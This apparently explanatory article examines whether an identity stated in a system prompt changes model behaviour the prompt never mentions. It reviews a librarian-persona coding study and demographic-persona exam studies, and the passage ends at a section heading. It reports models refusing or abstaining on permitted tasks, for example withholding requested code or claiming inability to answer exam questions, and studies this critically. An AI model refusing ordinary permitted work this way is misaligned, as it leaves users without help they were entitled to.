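# Does an identity stated in a prompt make a language model do things the prompt never mentions?

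## What counts as behaviour the prompt never mentioned

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to write replies. Developers who build a chatbot on such a model usually put the same text, called a prompt, before every conversation to steer the chatbot. Suppose one developer writes "decline coding questions" and another writes only "you are a research librarian". If the first chatbot turns away a user who wants a sorting function, it has followed an instruction. The second developer never mentioned code or refusals, but that chatbot may also turn the user away, as Salomon, Israel and colleagues found in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026). There are several ways to explain the second refusal. Before comparing them, we need to define what counts as unmentioned behaviour.

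### System prompts and personas

The standing text is usually called the *system prompt*. The developer normally writes it, and the model gives it priority over what users type. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, uses the term "developer message" and compares it to a function in a programming language, with the user's messages as the arguments. The guide recommends opening with a section headed "Identity", which covers the assistant's communication style and goals as well as who it is, followed by a separate section headed "Instructions". Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* likewise advises developers to give the company's model, Claude, a role, and adds that "even a single sentence makes a difference." Anthropic earlier advised developers to use the system prompt only for the role and to put task instructions in the user's turn. The sample role was "You are a seasoned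 data scientist at a Fortune 500 company", which doesn't describe how such a person works.

Developers who follow this advice give the model an identity and hope for its good effects. If the identity also causes behaviour the prompt never mentions, they can't find that behaviour by rereading the prompt. It will show up when the model is used, perhaps as a help-desk assistant turning away requests it could have handled.

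From here on, *persona* means any description of a person or character that the developer tells the model to be. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, use the word more narrowly, for a written profile of fixed traits, demographics and attitudes. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the pattern of behaviour that a model expresses from the system prompt that elicits it. That distinction matters here because the question is how much of the pattern the prompt already described.

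Some personas are *role identities*, which give only who someone is, such as an occupation, a group or a life story. Others are *trait profiles*, which give dispositions, such as "very agreeable" or a set of scores on the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Researchers use trait profiles to see whether a model's conduct follows the stated trait. Real prompts often mix an identity with plain rules. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reproduces a prompt that gives a biography of "Carlos the Duck", a resident of Baltimore's Inner Harbor, followed by a rule that every response must consist of quacks or descriptions of the duck's actions. If a model quacks under this prompt, that shows it can follow the rule, but not what it would have done with the biography alone.

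### Three conditions

*Trait generalisation* is behaviour that fits the stated identity but that the prompt does not name or ask for. Salomon and colleagues also call it *identity enactment*, but that term is best kept for cases where the model speaks or acts as the character. Behaviour must meet three conditions to count as trait generalisation.

First, the prompt must contain neither an instruction to perform the behaviour nor a description of it. One of the engineer personas in the librarian study includes the remark that his code is "usually shorter than your teammates". A model that then writes short code may simply be matching this remark, even though it isn't an instruction. A sentence that describes the behaviour being measured is called a *cue sentence*.

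The behaviour must also fit the identity, and many persona effects do not. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using personas that consisted only of a name or a favourite colour. For each of these irrelevant personas, they subtracted the model's score without a persona from its score with one and kept the worst difference, which should be zero. In some cases, the score dropped by almost 30 percentage points. If a model does worse at algebra after reading that its favourite colour is green, the persona has changed its behaviour, but the change does not fit the identity, because liking green has nothing to do with algebra.

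The same researchers also measured fit. They wrote down the order in which they expected personas to perform, from "uneducated" up to graduate-level education, and compared it with the observed order using Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for complete reversal. The effects of education and expertise were often inconsistent or negligible. The definition can still borrow their practice of recording expectations before seeing results, because fit is a judgement, and almost any behaviour will seem in character to someone who has just seen it. The judgement of fit deserves less trust in a *post hoc analysis*, where researchers define a measure after seeing the data, which is how the librarian's refusals came to light.

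Last, the behaviour must not occur without the identity or, since models choose their words partly at random, must at least occur clearly less often. Running the same requests with no persona gives a baseline, but this is not enough, because any change of wording can shift a model's output. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, therefore added a *paraphrase control*, running "helpful assistant" and 29 rewordings of it alongside 162 other personas on seven models. Scores under the rewordings mostly stayed close to the no-persona baseline, while scores under the other personas varied much more, by as much as 38.56 percentage points between best and worst on one test of truthfulness. A persona effect no larger than the variation among the rewordings is probably an effect of wording.

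Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much the comparison matters in *ANIMASK*. They had six models play the characters in 40 stories and stopped at each choice with consequences, 3,846 in all. At each one, they removed the persona but kept the character's name, location and factual memories, then let the model choose again. A judge model labelled every action by how hard the character pushed, from yielding to crossing a line by force or deceit. Adherence is the probability that *y*, the label of the action taken with the persona, is in *I*, the set of labels that the persona supports. Efficacy is the probability that *y* is in *I* and differs from *y*⁰, the label of the action taken without the persona.

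Among characters that could still describe themselves well in interviews, adherence ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models, and efficacy from 0.07 to 0.18. In about three-quarters of choices, the model's default was already compatible with the persona. Checking only for fit would therefore have overstated the personas' demonstrated influence several times over, which is why a comparison without the identity is needed. The labels are coarse, so a persona may change an action without changing its label. The personas also spelled out dispositions and goals, so the study is not a test of trait generalisation as such.

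### From named to associated behaviour

A behaviour can be more or less absent from a prompt's text. A prompt can convey a behaviour in at least five ways, listed here from most to least explicit.

1. *Named.* The behaviour stands in the text, as an order or as a description. In one of OpenAI's code samples the instruction is "Talk like a pirate." and the user's question concerns semicolons in JavaScript. "Decline coding questions" belongs here, as do the duck's quacks and every cue sentence.
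2. *Mirrored.* The developer orders the model to keep to what the persona would know or could do, without listing what that is. *Modeling realistic human behavior using generative agents in a multimodal transport system* (2025), which simulates travellers in Toulouse, has a prompt of this type: where the persona is unlikely to know something, "you must pretend you don't know it either". A simulated baker who cannot explain tax law under that prompt is obeying, even though tax law appears nowhere in it.
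3. *Described.* A trait word sums the behaviour up. The developer writes "you are extremely cautious" and the model qualifies every answer. It has only had to unpack the adjective.
4. *Implied.* The ordinary meaning of the identity includes the behaviour. "You are a person with primary school level education", one of the personas in *Principled Personas*, leads one to expect wrong answers about university physics, and a reader who did not expect them would not have understood the phrase.
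5. *Associated.* The identity and the behaviour merely tend to go together in people's minds, or in what people write. Luz de Araujo and Roth quote an example from earlier work by Gupta and colleagues, in which a model with the persona of a physically disabled person apologised that it was "unable to perform mathematical calculations". Disability of that kind has no bearing on arithmetic. The link is a stereotype.

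The librarian persona's refusal of coding requests is also associated behaviour, though the stereotype is milder. A librarian's job neither includes programming nor rules it out.

Named behaviour does not meet the definition, and neither does mirrored behaviour, because the developer asked for it in general terms. Described behaviour is a borderline case, and whether it qualifies depends on how much of the behaviour the adjective already conveys. For implied and associated behaviour, the text no longer settles the question. As the link between identity and behaviour loosens down the list, we can be surer that the prompt did not ask for the behaviour, but it becomes easier to doubt that the behaviour fits the identity.

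### A pirate and a vegetarian

*Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a paper on methods of defensive training, lists five system prompts for pirate speech. One begins "Talk like a pirate at all times" and specifies "arr" and "ahoy". Another begins "You are a salty old buccaneer telling tales aboard your ship" and adds that every answer should sound like a pirate's. Without that addition, the second prompt would state only an identity. If the model still wrote "arr", that behaviour would meet all three conditions: the word is not in the prompt, it suits a buccaneer, and chatbots do not ordinarily use it.

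If a model is told that it is a pirate and then talks like one, the definition correctly counts this as trait generalisation, though that may seem too generous. We learn little from this case, because the pirate of popular fiction is mostly a way of talking. The prompt implies the pirate speech, and a developer who wrote it would expect that. We would learn more if the model also started getting long division wrong, which the prompt doesn't imply.

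Suppose the system prompt is "you are a vegetarian" and the model refuses a user's request for a steak recipe. Being a vegetarian means not eating meat, so the prompt implies that the model should not answer "steak" when asked what it had for dinner. Some vegetarians would also refuse to tell someone else how to cook a steak, but many would not. The refusal is therefore associated behaviour, because it depends on a further assumption about how vegetarians treat other people's meals. Since the same prompt can imply one behaviour and only be associated with another, a position on the scale describes a prompt and a behaviour together.

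Real vegetarians also have other identities, and which one they act on depends on the situation. Harry and Feng, following the economists Akerlof and Kranton, define identity as a person's sense of belonging to a social group, together with that group's norms of conduct. A vegetarian whose guest asks how long to grill a steak may well answer as a host. The prompt gives the model only the vegetarian identity, so a refusal to answer can seem more in character than it would from a real vegetarian hosting a guest.

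A model might also refuse to give a meat recipe for reasons that don't depend on being a vegetarian. If the developer had written "you are the recipe assistant of a vegetarian restaurant", the model might infer that the restaurant wants only vegetarian recipes, and an employee with no objection to meat would do the same. This is an example of *implied scope*, the limits on a deployment that a model may infer from a system prompt that doesn't state them. A refusal for this reason can look exactly like a refusal out of conviction.

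### Four things that can happen

The librarian chatbot could respond in several ways to the user who wants a sorting function. It may stay in character and still do the job, by writing a correct function and wishing the user a pleasant day from the reference desk. It may write the function but warn that it is no programmer. This is *hedging*, which means doing the task while qualifying or disclaiming one's competence or certainty. It may decline and send the user elsewhere. Or it may do the task worse, by providing a function that fails on an empty list without commenting on the flaw.

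*Abstention* is not answering, or not doing the task, whatever reason the model gives. A *false refusal* is an abstention in which the model treats a harmless request as harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python script. "I'm only a librarian" is an abstention but not a false refusal, because the chatbot has not treated the sorting function as dangerous.

A persona can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares characters that share one build and differ only in their persona text. When asked about honest feedback on a friend's weak novel, two of them sounded clearly different but gave much the same advice. When asked about a colleague who takes credit for the user's work, they suggested nearly identical wording. The persona did affect how complete the characters' factual answers were, so a persona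 that changes only the voice on one kind of question may change the substance on another.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven models in the roles of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000. At the start of a conversation, the models in character answered harmful requests more often than the same models without a persona, but they also refused harmless requests more often. These two changes would partly cancel in an overall refusal rate. In most rounds the models in character were also less accurate at meeting precise constraints on the form of an answer. Scoring can also conflate refusal with bad programming, because automatic tests give zero to a reply with no code in it and that zero counts towards the average.

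A model's *self-report*, its answers to a questionnaire about itself, is not one of the four outcomes and predicts them poorly. In *ANIMASK*, the persona of a character named Isolde Varne puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. The model playing her affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 out of 100 for her traits. At a point in the story where the persona implied using force, the model chose something more cautious, as it also did without the persona. Zhang and colleagues compared how well a character described its traits with how often the persona changed what it did. Across 546 pairings of character and model, the rank correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.09, depending on the model.

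## A research librarian asked to write code

Salomon and colleagues at Bluebear Security published the librarian study in July 2026. They wanted to know whether an engineer's biography in the system prompt changes the code a model writes. They included the librarian only for comparison and had not planned to count her refusals.

### Four prompts and twelve tasks

The study compared four system prompts: a neutral one with no persona, and three with the personas of Maya and Ron, both software engineers, and Linnea, a research librarian. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did twelve programming tasks five times under each prompt. That makes 480 completions, or 60 for each pairing of model and prompt.

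The model had to find and fix a bug in four of the tasks, tidy up a working but poorly organized module in four, and write a program to a specification in four. Half the tasks were in Python and half in TypeScript. Each task came with 8 to 11 executable tests, and a response's correctness score was the fraction its code passed. A response with no code block scored zero.

Linnea's text gives her profession and her background in library science. It doesn't mention code, the length or format of answers, hedging or declining. Salomon and colleagues searched it for whole words connected with code, length or behaviour and found none. This search could miss a sentence that implies the behaviour, such as one about sending readers to the right specialist. Anyone can check for one in the study's supplement, which includes the full text of every prompt.

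The researchers included Linnea to control for prompt length. Adding a biography makes the system prompt longer, and a longer prompt might change a model's output whatever the biography is about. If only the engineers' expertise mattered, a similar biography unrelated to programming should make no difference. The researchers therefore hypothesized that results under Linnea would be equivalent to results with no persona.

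Every user prompt ended with the same two sentences. The first was "Provide the code as a complete code block in the appropriate language." The second allowed other content before or after the block. Because the first sentence explicitly asked for code, a vague task can't explain the responses that had none. The second sentence let the model talk about itself, and a stricter "code only" rule might have suppressed some of the disclaimers. Both sentences were the same for all four prompts and both models, so they can't explain why one combination of prompt and model produced different behavior.

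### Disclaimers, missing code and lower scores

With Linnea's prompt, Opus added an in-character disclaimer to 55 of its 60 responses, mentioning that it was a librarian or not a programmer. Twelve responses contained no code. Mean correctness was 0.67, compared with 0.92 without a persona. GPT-5.5 received the same prompt and produced no disclaimers or refusals in 59 responses, with a mean correctness of 0.945. The sixtieth response hit the length limit and came back empty, so the researchers left it out.

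Opus withheld code twelve times with the persona, and it must have done so less often without it. The published baseline mean was 0.92 over 60 responses, which allows at most five zero scores even if every other response was perfect.

The researchers' planned test for Linnea used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. They would have accepted equivalence if the whole 95% confidence interval for *d* lay between −0.3 and +0.3. On Opus, *d* was −0.81 for correctness and −0.90 for output length, and both intervals ruled out equivalence. On GPT-5.5, the test was inconclusive. Salomon and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 under Linnea as indistinguishable from its baseline, but although they found no difference, the test did not establish that there was none.

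They conclude from the Opus result that the prompt's content, not its length, was responsible. The failed equivalence test can't establish that by itself, because a pure effect of length would also have moved Linnea's results away from the baseline. The engineers' results are better evidence, because their biographies also lengthened the prompt, yet correctness on Opus fell much less (*d* = −0.28 for Maya and −0.17 for Ron), and both intervals included zero. The disclaimers are also evidence for content, since a long prompt about something else would be unlikely to make a model mention librarianship.

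The study lacks a paraphrase control. It uses one text about one librarian, so we don't know how much rewording that text would change the counts.

### The engineers and the cue sentence

Ron at first seems an even better example of a persona affecting what a model does. He is a minimalist who distrusts abstraction and has spent about six years at small startups. On Opus, his prompt cut the visible text of responses by 30% and made the code more similar in structure from one run to the next (*d* = 1.11), but it did not make the code more correct.

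But Ron's biography contains the cue sentence about his code being shorter than his teammates', and a second one about his short review comments. Opus may have written as a startup minimalist would, or it may simply have matched the cue, and both explanations predict the same output. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that testing more models would not help, because each could be following the same sentence. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to remove the sentence and keep the rest of the biography.

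Even then, Ron would be a weaker case than Linnea. "Minimalist" is a trait word, and for a programmer it largely means writing short code. Maya's prompt has a similar problem, although it contains no instruction about length. She has about seven years' experience of long-lived backend systems, breaks up large functions and prefers explicit interfaces. Opus wrote somewhat more under her prompt (*d* = 0.33), as one might expect from a programmer with those habits. The researchers rest their claim about unmentioned behaviour on Linnea alone, because her prompt describes only who she is, while the engineers' prompts also describe how they work.

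### Where the missing points went

The drop from 0.92 to 0.67 could mean that Opus wrote worse code as a librarian, that it sometimes wrote none, or both. The results by task help separate these explanations. Each row covers five runs per model, except for GPT-5.5, which has four on the first TypeScript program from scratch.

| Task | Opus: disclaimers | Opus: no code | Opus: correctness | GPT-5.5: correctness |
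|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug, Python 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Debug, Python 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Debug, TypeScript 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Debug, TypeScript 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| From scratch, Python 1 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| From scratch, Python 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| From scratch, TypeScript 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| From scratch, TypeScript 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
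| Refactor, Python 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Refactor, Python 2 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refactor, TypeScript 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Refactor, TypeScript 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

All twelve responses without code came from three of the four tasks that asked for a program from scratch. Opus never wrote either of the two TypeScript programs, and it skipped one of the Python programs in two of five runs. It wrote the other Python program every time and passed every test. In the debugging and refactoring tasks, the user supplied existing code, and Opus always returned some. Perhaps correcting someone else's code seems less out of character for a librarian than writing a new program, but the study can't test that idea, and the Python program that Opus always wrote doesn't fit it.

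From the table, we can estimate that missing code explains roughly three-quarters of the 0.25 drop. If the twelve responses without code had scored 0.92, the baseline average, they would have added 12 × 0.92 = 11.04 points to the total, or 0.18 per response across all 60. The share would be about four-fifths if Opus would otherwise have solved those three tasks perfectly, as GPT-5.5 did.

The remaining 48 responses average about 0.84, which is below 0.92, so Opus may also have written slightly worse code as a librarian. Most of the lost points come from two debugging tasks, which scored 0.38 and 0.55, and one refactoring task, which scored 0.73. GPT-5.5 also scored lowest on those two debugging tasks, which suggests they were harder than the rest. We can't attribute the losses to the persona without Opus's scores on the same tasks with no persona, and the table covers only Linnea. On four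 of the tasks where Opus always gave code, its code passed every test despite the disclaimers.

In 43 of the 60 responses, Opus gave a disclaimer about being a librarian and then wrote the code. In 12 it gave a disclaimer and no code, and in 5 it wrote code without a disclaimer. We can work out these counts from the table because every response in the three tasks with refusals carried a disclaimer.

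Salomon and colleagues also compare correctness with and without a disclaimer, but the choice of tasks confounds the comparison. The 55 responses with a disclaimer average 0.65 and the five without average 0.87. The 55 include all twelve refusals, which scored zero, while the five all come from tasks in which Opus never refused. Without the refusals, the remaining 43 responses with a disclaimer average about 0.83, which shrinks the gap from 0.22 to 0.04. Given that small gap and only five responses without a disclaimer, there's no good evidence here that a disclaimer predicts worse code once the model has written some.

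### What the text pattern counts

Salomon and colleagues noticed the disclaimers and refusals after collecting the data and then wrote definitions for them. A script counts a disclaimer if the model makes a first-person assertion within 40 characters of "librarian" or of a phrase such as "not a programmer". It also counts phrases such as "not my area" and "wrong Linnea". Someone very likely added the last phrase after reading the responses.

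A response that opens "I'm a librarian" and then gives a confident solution would count as a disclaimer, even though it is speaking in character rather than hedging, as we would expect from almost any persona. The figure of 55 therefore includes both responses that only speak as Linnea and responses that doubt whether she can program. The doubt is far more interesting, but we can't tell from the count how often it occurred.

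The researchers call their counts a lower bound, because a fixed list of phrases will miss disclaimers that are worded differently. That's reasonable for disclaimers in their broad sense, but the count could be too low or too high for hedging in the narrower sense. They released the raw responses and the script, so someone could settle this by reading 60 texts and sorting them by hand.

The measure of refusal is simpler. A response counts as a refusal if it ended normally and contained no fenced code block, the standard way to mark off code in a chatbot's reply. This test would wrongly include a program pasted in as ordinary text and miss a polite refusal that came with a three-line example in a code block. Both risks seem minor because the user had asked for a code block. All twelve responses also matched the disclaimer pattern, meaning that the model mentioned its supposed profession or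 its lack of expertise, so they are abstentions and not false refusals.

Still, the count doesn't show why the model withheld the code. It may have been playing someone who can't program, or it may have inferred that writing software was outside a library assistant's job.

### Why sixty responses are not sixty observations

Each of the sixty responses came from one of only twelve tasks. When Opus had declined a task once, it tended to decline it again, so the fifth run added little to what the first four had shown. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, the *design effect*:

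design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of responses per task and ρ (rho) is the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how alike responses to the same task are. If ρ is 0, responses to the same task are no more alike than responses to different tasks, so the design effect is 1 and all 60 responses count as independent. If ρ is 1, every response to a task gives the same result, so the design effect is 5 and the 60 responses carry only as much information as 60 / 5 = 12 independent ones, one per task.

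We can estimate ρ for the refusals from the table. The overall refusal rate is 12/60 = 0.20. Two tasks had a rate of 1, one had 0.4 and nine had 0. An analysis of variance compares the variation between tasks with the variation within them:

- Between tasks, the squared distances of the twelve rates from 0.20 add up to 1.68. Multiplying by the 5 runs and dividing by 11 degrees of freedom gives 0.764.
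- Within tasks, only the one with two refusals in five runs varies at all. It contributes 1.2, which we divide by 48 degrees of freedom to get 0.025.
- The estimate of ρ is then (0.764 − 0.025) / (0.764 + 4 × 0.025), or about 0.86.

The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.86, or about 4.4. For estimating how often Opus refuses coding tasks under this prompt, the 60 responses therefore carry about as much information as 14 independent ones (60 / 4.4). This raises the standard error of the 20% refusal rate from about 5 percentage points to about 11. Twelve tasks give only a rough estimate of ρ, but any value near 0.86 leads to the same conclusion.

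The same calculation reduces the effective sample size much less for the disclaimers. They appeared in at least three of five runs on every task, so tasks differed little. The estimate of ρ is about 0.04 and the design effect is about 1.15, so the 60 responses give about as much information as 52 independent ones.

A sign test over tasks shows the same contrast. Opus gave more disclaimers than GPT-5.5 on all twelve tasks. If the two models were equally prone to them, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. Opus refused more often on only three tasks, and neither model refused on the other nine. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven one time in four. So the difference between the models is well supported for disclaimers but much less so for refusals on coding tasks in general, even though Opus refused those two TypeScript tasks ten times out of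 ten.

The study's statistics show the same weakness. Salomon and colleagues tested for an *interaction*, meaning that the personas affect one model differently from the other. Their planned analysis allowed some tasks to be harder than others but assumed that a persona shifts the score by the same amount on every task. Under that assumption, the interaction for correctness appeared highly significant (*p* = 4.1 × 10⁻⁸). But the assumption is poor, because the table shows that Linnea's prompt reduced scores on two tasks to zero and left Opus with perfect scores on four others. When the researchers clustered errors by task, *p* rose to 0.116, well short of significance.

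The result for output length held up better. When length was measured in *tokens*, the chunks of text that a model produces and the provider bills for, the interaction had *p* = 0.0074 after clustering, just below the study's threshold of 0.0083. One task prompt had accidentally included notes about its hidden tests, and excluding that task raised *p* to 0.0185, above the threshold. The interaction for visible characters was strong with or without that task, but the researchers made this their main measure only after seeing the data. They also warn that a clustered test on twelve tasks is fragile, so *p* = 0.116 does not prove that the models respond alike.

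The design is narrowest in its sample, which has only one non-programmer persona, Linnea, and one model that reacted to it. More runs would not fix this, because a claim about what non-programmer personas do to models needs several personas and several models.

GPT-5.5's lack of refusals also calls for some caution. If runs on the same task were perfectly alike, twelve tasks with no refusals would still be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 22%. Six of GPT-5.5's completions also hit the length limit and returned no text, all on the first TypeScript program from scratch. Four came under Maya's prompt and one each under Ron's and Linnea's. Six of fifteen persona runs against none of five baseline runs is too little data to support a conclusion, but it's a reason not to describe GPT-5.5 as unaffected by personas.

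### What the researchers had promised to test

A pre-registration is a dated plan in which researchers fix their hypotheses and tests before they collect data. It stops them from searching the results for something striking and then claiming they had been looking for it. Salomon and colleagues took theirs seriously because earlier rounds of the project had gone wrong. In one round, they signed the plan on the day they collected the data. In another, they ran six models when the plan named two. A trial version of the software also produced invented token counts that matched the expected result, and the analysis would have treated them as real. For the final study, the software called the models only after it found an outside signature at least 24 hours old.

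The plan covers the comparison between Linnea and the baseline, so the finding that her prompt changed correctness and output length on Opus comes from a planned test, although it contradicts the hypothesis. The plan also covers the interaction between persona and model for output length in tokens. That interaction had *p* = 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ without the six truncated completions and *p* = 0.008 with them, which is barely under the threshold.

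In a pilot, both models passed nearly all the tests, which left no room for a persona to improve the correctness score. The researchers therefore signed an amendment before the main run that demoted correctness from a main outcome to a background measure. Linnea's prompt still lowered the score, which had plenty of room to fall.

The plan didn't cover the disclaimers and refusals, and someone judged that they fit a librarian only after reading them. This doesn't make the counts wrong, since Opus did produce twelve responses without code and a different definition probably wouldn't change that. But it means we don't know how many other patterns the researchers might have noticed and reported instead, such as excessive footnotes or frequent references to catalogues. Salomon and colleagues label the result exploratory and ask for a pre-registered replication with several personas and models.

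### Librarians in an earlier test

Three years earlier, models had brought up librarianship without anyone telling them to be librarians. In 2023 the Harvard Library Innovation Lab asked five models for a short justification for removing Toni Morrison's novel *The Bluest Eye* from "my library's shelves" as unsuitable for children. Each model answered 55 times, across eleven randomness settings. About three-quarters of the 275 answers supplied a justification, often with reservations. Meta's Llama 2 70B consistently refused and often cited library principles such as intellectual freedom. The smaller Llama 2 13B repeatedly introduced itself "as a responsible and caring librarian". The prompt mentioned only the user's library, so these refusals can't count as the effect of an assigned identity. Librarians' values didn't determine the response either, because some answers cited a library's duty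 to its community as a reason to remove the book. Small changes of wording also had large effects. Llama 2 13B refused most of the time when the prompt said "minors" instead of "children". We should therefore be wary of any result that rests on a single wording, including Linnea's.

### Later models and a much larger test

The models in the librarian study are no longer their makers' newest. Anthropic announced Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, on 24 July (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and Opus 5.5 in September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). OpenAI has also moved on from GPT-5.5, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a tutorial site, lists GPT-6.2 among the November releases. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the librarian study.

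The closest match is a much larger experiment on a slightly different question. In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 542 Python problems from two standard collections, under personas that varied in gender, country or occupation, with 234 occupations in all. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to Nemotron 3 Super 120B and included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B but no Claude model. The experiment's archive holds 30.73 million programs.

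With so many groups, some will differ from others by luck. Eren and colleagues therefore measured how widely the average results of the different occupations were spread and compared this with what chance would produce. They shuffled the results among the occupations within each problem, 1,000 times over, and computed the spread each time. Shuffling keeps the problems and the number of results per occupation as they were but breaks any link between occupation and result. The excess spread is

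σ(excess) = √ max(0, σ(observed)² − σ(shuffled)²)

Before the correction, country seemed to matter most in 12 of 14 pairings of model and problem collection. Afterwards, the typical spread between countries was exactly what shuffling produced. Each country had too few results for the comparison, so the averages had varied by chance.

Occupation affected the form of the code. The spread in CodeBLEU, a score for how closely a program resembles a reference solution, exceeded chance in 10 of the 14 pairings. But the effect was tiny, with a median excess of 0.141 points. In the six pairings with complete data and high pass rates, the median excess in length was about a fifth of a line, and occupation had no significant effect on whether programs passed their tests. It did affect pass rates in six other pairings, all involving Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B or Gemma 4 31B. Even so, no occupation did consistently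 badly. The rankings of occupations by pass rate were almost unrelated from one pairing to another, with a median correlation of 0.001.

Non-programming occupations did not consistently have the lowest pass rates across models, as one might expect if such personas generally made models decline to code. This counts against a general effect, but it's compatible with a strong effect on one model, which is what Salomon and colleagues found. The larger experiment, by Eren and colleagues, could also have missed refusals for two reasons. First, they did not count disclaimers or refusals, and they describe running the tests on programs that a computer could parse, so a reply without a program may never have counted as a failure. Second, their personas were occupational labels inserted into a prompt, whereas Linnea had a name and a biography, and a job title alone may influence a model less.

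## Demographic personas that say they cannot answer

The same pattern appeared three years before the librarian study, in a much larger test. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023, presented at ICLR 2024) assigned demographic personas to OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and gave it exam questions. When given the persona of a physically disabled person, the model often replied that it could not answer. But their prompts, unlike Linnea's, included an instruction to keep to the persona's nature or abilities, which makes the results harder to interpret.

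### Nineteen personas and a "Human"

The 19 personas covered disability, religion, race, gender and politics. Each was a short phrase such as "an Asian person" or "a lifelong Republican". The model answered 3,949 questions from 24 datasets. Twenty-two of the datasets were subjects from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam with subjects ranging from abstract algebra to professional law. The other two contained questions about sports and 257 small Python programming tasks. A person's religion or disability does not affect the right answer to any of the questions.

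Gupta and colleagues put each persona into three differently worded instructions and ran each version three times, so ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy on each dataset is an average of nine runs. They tested the other three models (GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 2 70B and a later release of ChatGPT-3.5) on only twelve personas, with one instruction and one run, so those results are less precise.

The multiple-choice prompts asked the model to show its work before it gave a letter, which let it explain why it couldn't answer. A script then searched the reply for a letter, and if the model had declined to choose one, the reply counted as an error.

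For comparison, the researchers ran the same instructions with "Human" in place of the persona, and also ran the questions with no persona instruction. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, so they used "Human" as the baseline. Hardly any human could pass exams in college chemistry, professional law and machine learning, so a model that followed the instructions literally should have done much worse. The instruction to match a person's abilities was evidently not enough to limit ChatGPT-3.5's performance.

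ChatGPT-3.5 also lost no significant accuracy as a man, a woman or a Caucasian person, which suggests that its "Human" persona was close to these. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) found a similar default in other models, whose replies without a demographic persona were closest in meaning to those they gave as middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, Caucasian or atheist characters. ChatGPT-3.5 did lose accuracy as an atheist, so the two findings don't match perfectly.

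### Abstentions and hidden errors

Accuracy was more than 35% lower under the physically disabled and religious personas than under the "Human" persona. These are relative drops, so a score of 60% would fall below 39%. The model did significantly worse under the physically disabled persona than under the able-bodied one on 23 of the 24 datasets.

The religious persona's losses fit the stereotype that religious people are weak in science. Its accuracy fell by 69% in college chemistry but only 11% in high school world history. The physically disabled persona's largest loss was 64%, in world history, which requires no physical effort. The model wrote in one reply about law that it was "unable to physically perform tasks such as conducting legal research", and in another it claimed to be unable to read anything about the sociologist Durkheim. It seems to have treated physical disability as a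 general incapacity. When the researchers asked it directly whether disabled people are worse at mathematics, it rejected the idea, so its answer was again a poor guide to its behavior in tasks.

Such replies count as abstentions under the definition used here, and the model gave various reasons for them. As an African person, it said it knew about culture and traditions rather than virtual memory. As a religious person, it once declined a question about measurement, saying it trusted in divine will instead. As an atheist, it declined a question about the poverty line, saying no higher power had drawn one. That last reply mentions atheism but has little to do with how atheists behave. The model stayed in character in all these cases, but a model can also object to the role itself.

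Abstentions made up 58% of errors for the physically disabled persona, 49% for the religious one and 35% for the atheist. For the political, racial and gender personas, they made up less than 11%. We can estimate how much of the disabled persona's loss came from missing answers. Let *a* be the model's accuracy as "Human", and take the drop as 35%:

- The disabled persona's error rate is 1 − 0.65*a*, and abstentions are 58% of that.
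- If the model would otherwise have answered those questions with its usual accuracy *a*, abstaining cost it 0.58*a*(1 − 0.65*a*).
- The whole drop is 0.35*a*, so the share due to abstention is 0.58(1 − 0.65*a*) / 0.35.

For any *a* between 0.5 and 0.7, this share is at least 90%. The same calculation for the religious persona gives about 76% to 95%. The estimate assumes that the model abstained on questions of ordinary difficulty. If it abstained mainly on hard ones, the true share is lower.

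Abstention can't explain the political personas' lower scores, because the model rarely abstained under them. To look for errors in the answers the model did give, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas using only the questions the model answered under both. This set changed from run to run, so they used a single instruction and a single run for each persona. The gap between the able-bodied and disabled personas shrank, as expected from the estimate above, but large gaps remained between other pairs. For example, the model scored 39% lower in college mathematics as a Donald Trump supporter than as a Barack Obama supporter.

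A user would find this kind of error harder to notice than an abstention, since the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The size of that gap is uncertain, though, because the mathematics set has only 99 questions. If the model had answered a third of them correctly as an Obama supporter, a 39% drop would mean about 13 fewer correct answers in one run.

The Python tasks are the most similar to the librarian study. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 49% lower on them with the persona of a Trump supporter than with that of an Obama supporter, and 44% lower as a religious person than as an atheist. The published error shares combine all datasets, so we can't tell from them whether the model withheld programs, as Opus did under Linnea's prompt, or wrote faulty ones.

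### An order to stay in character

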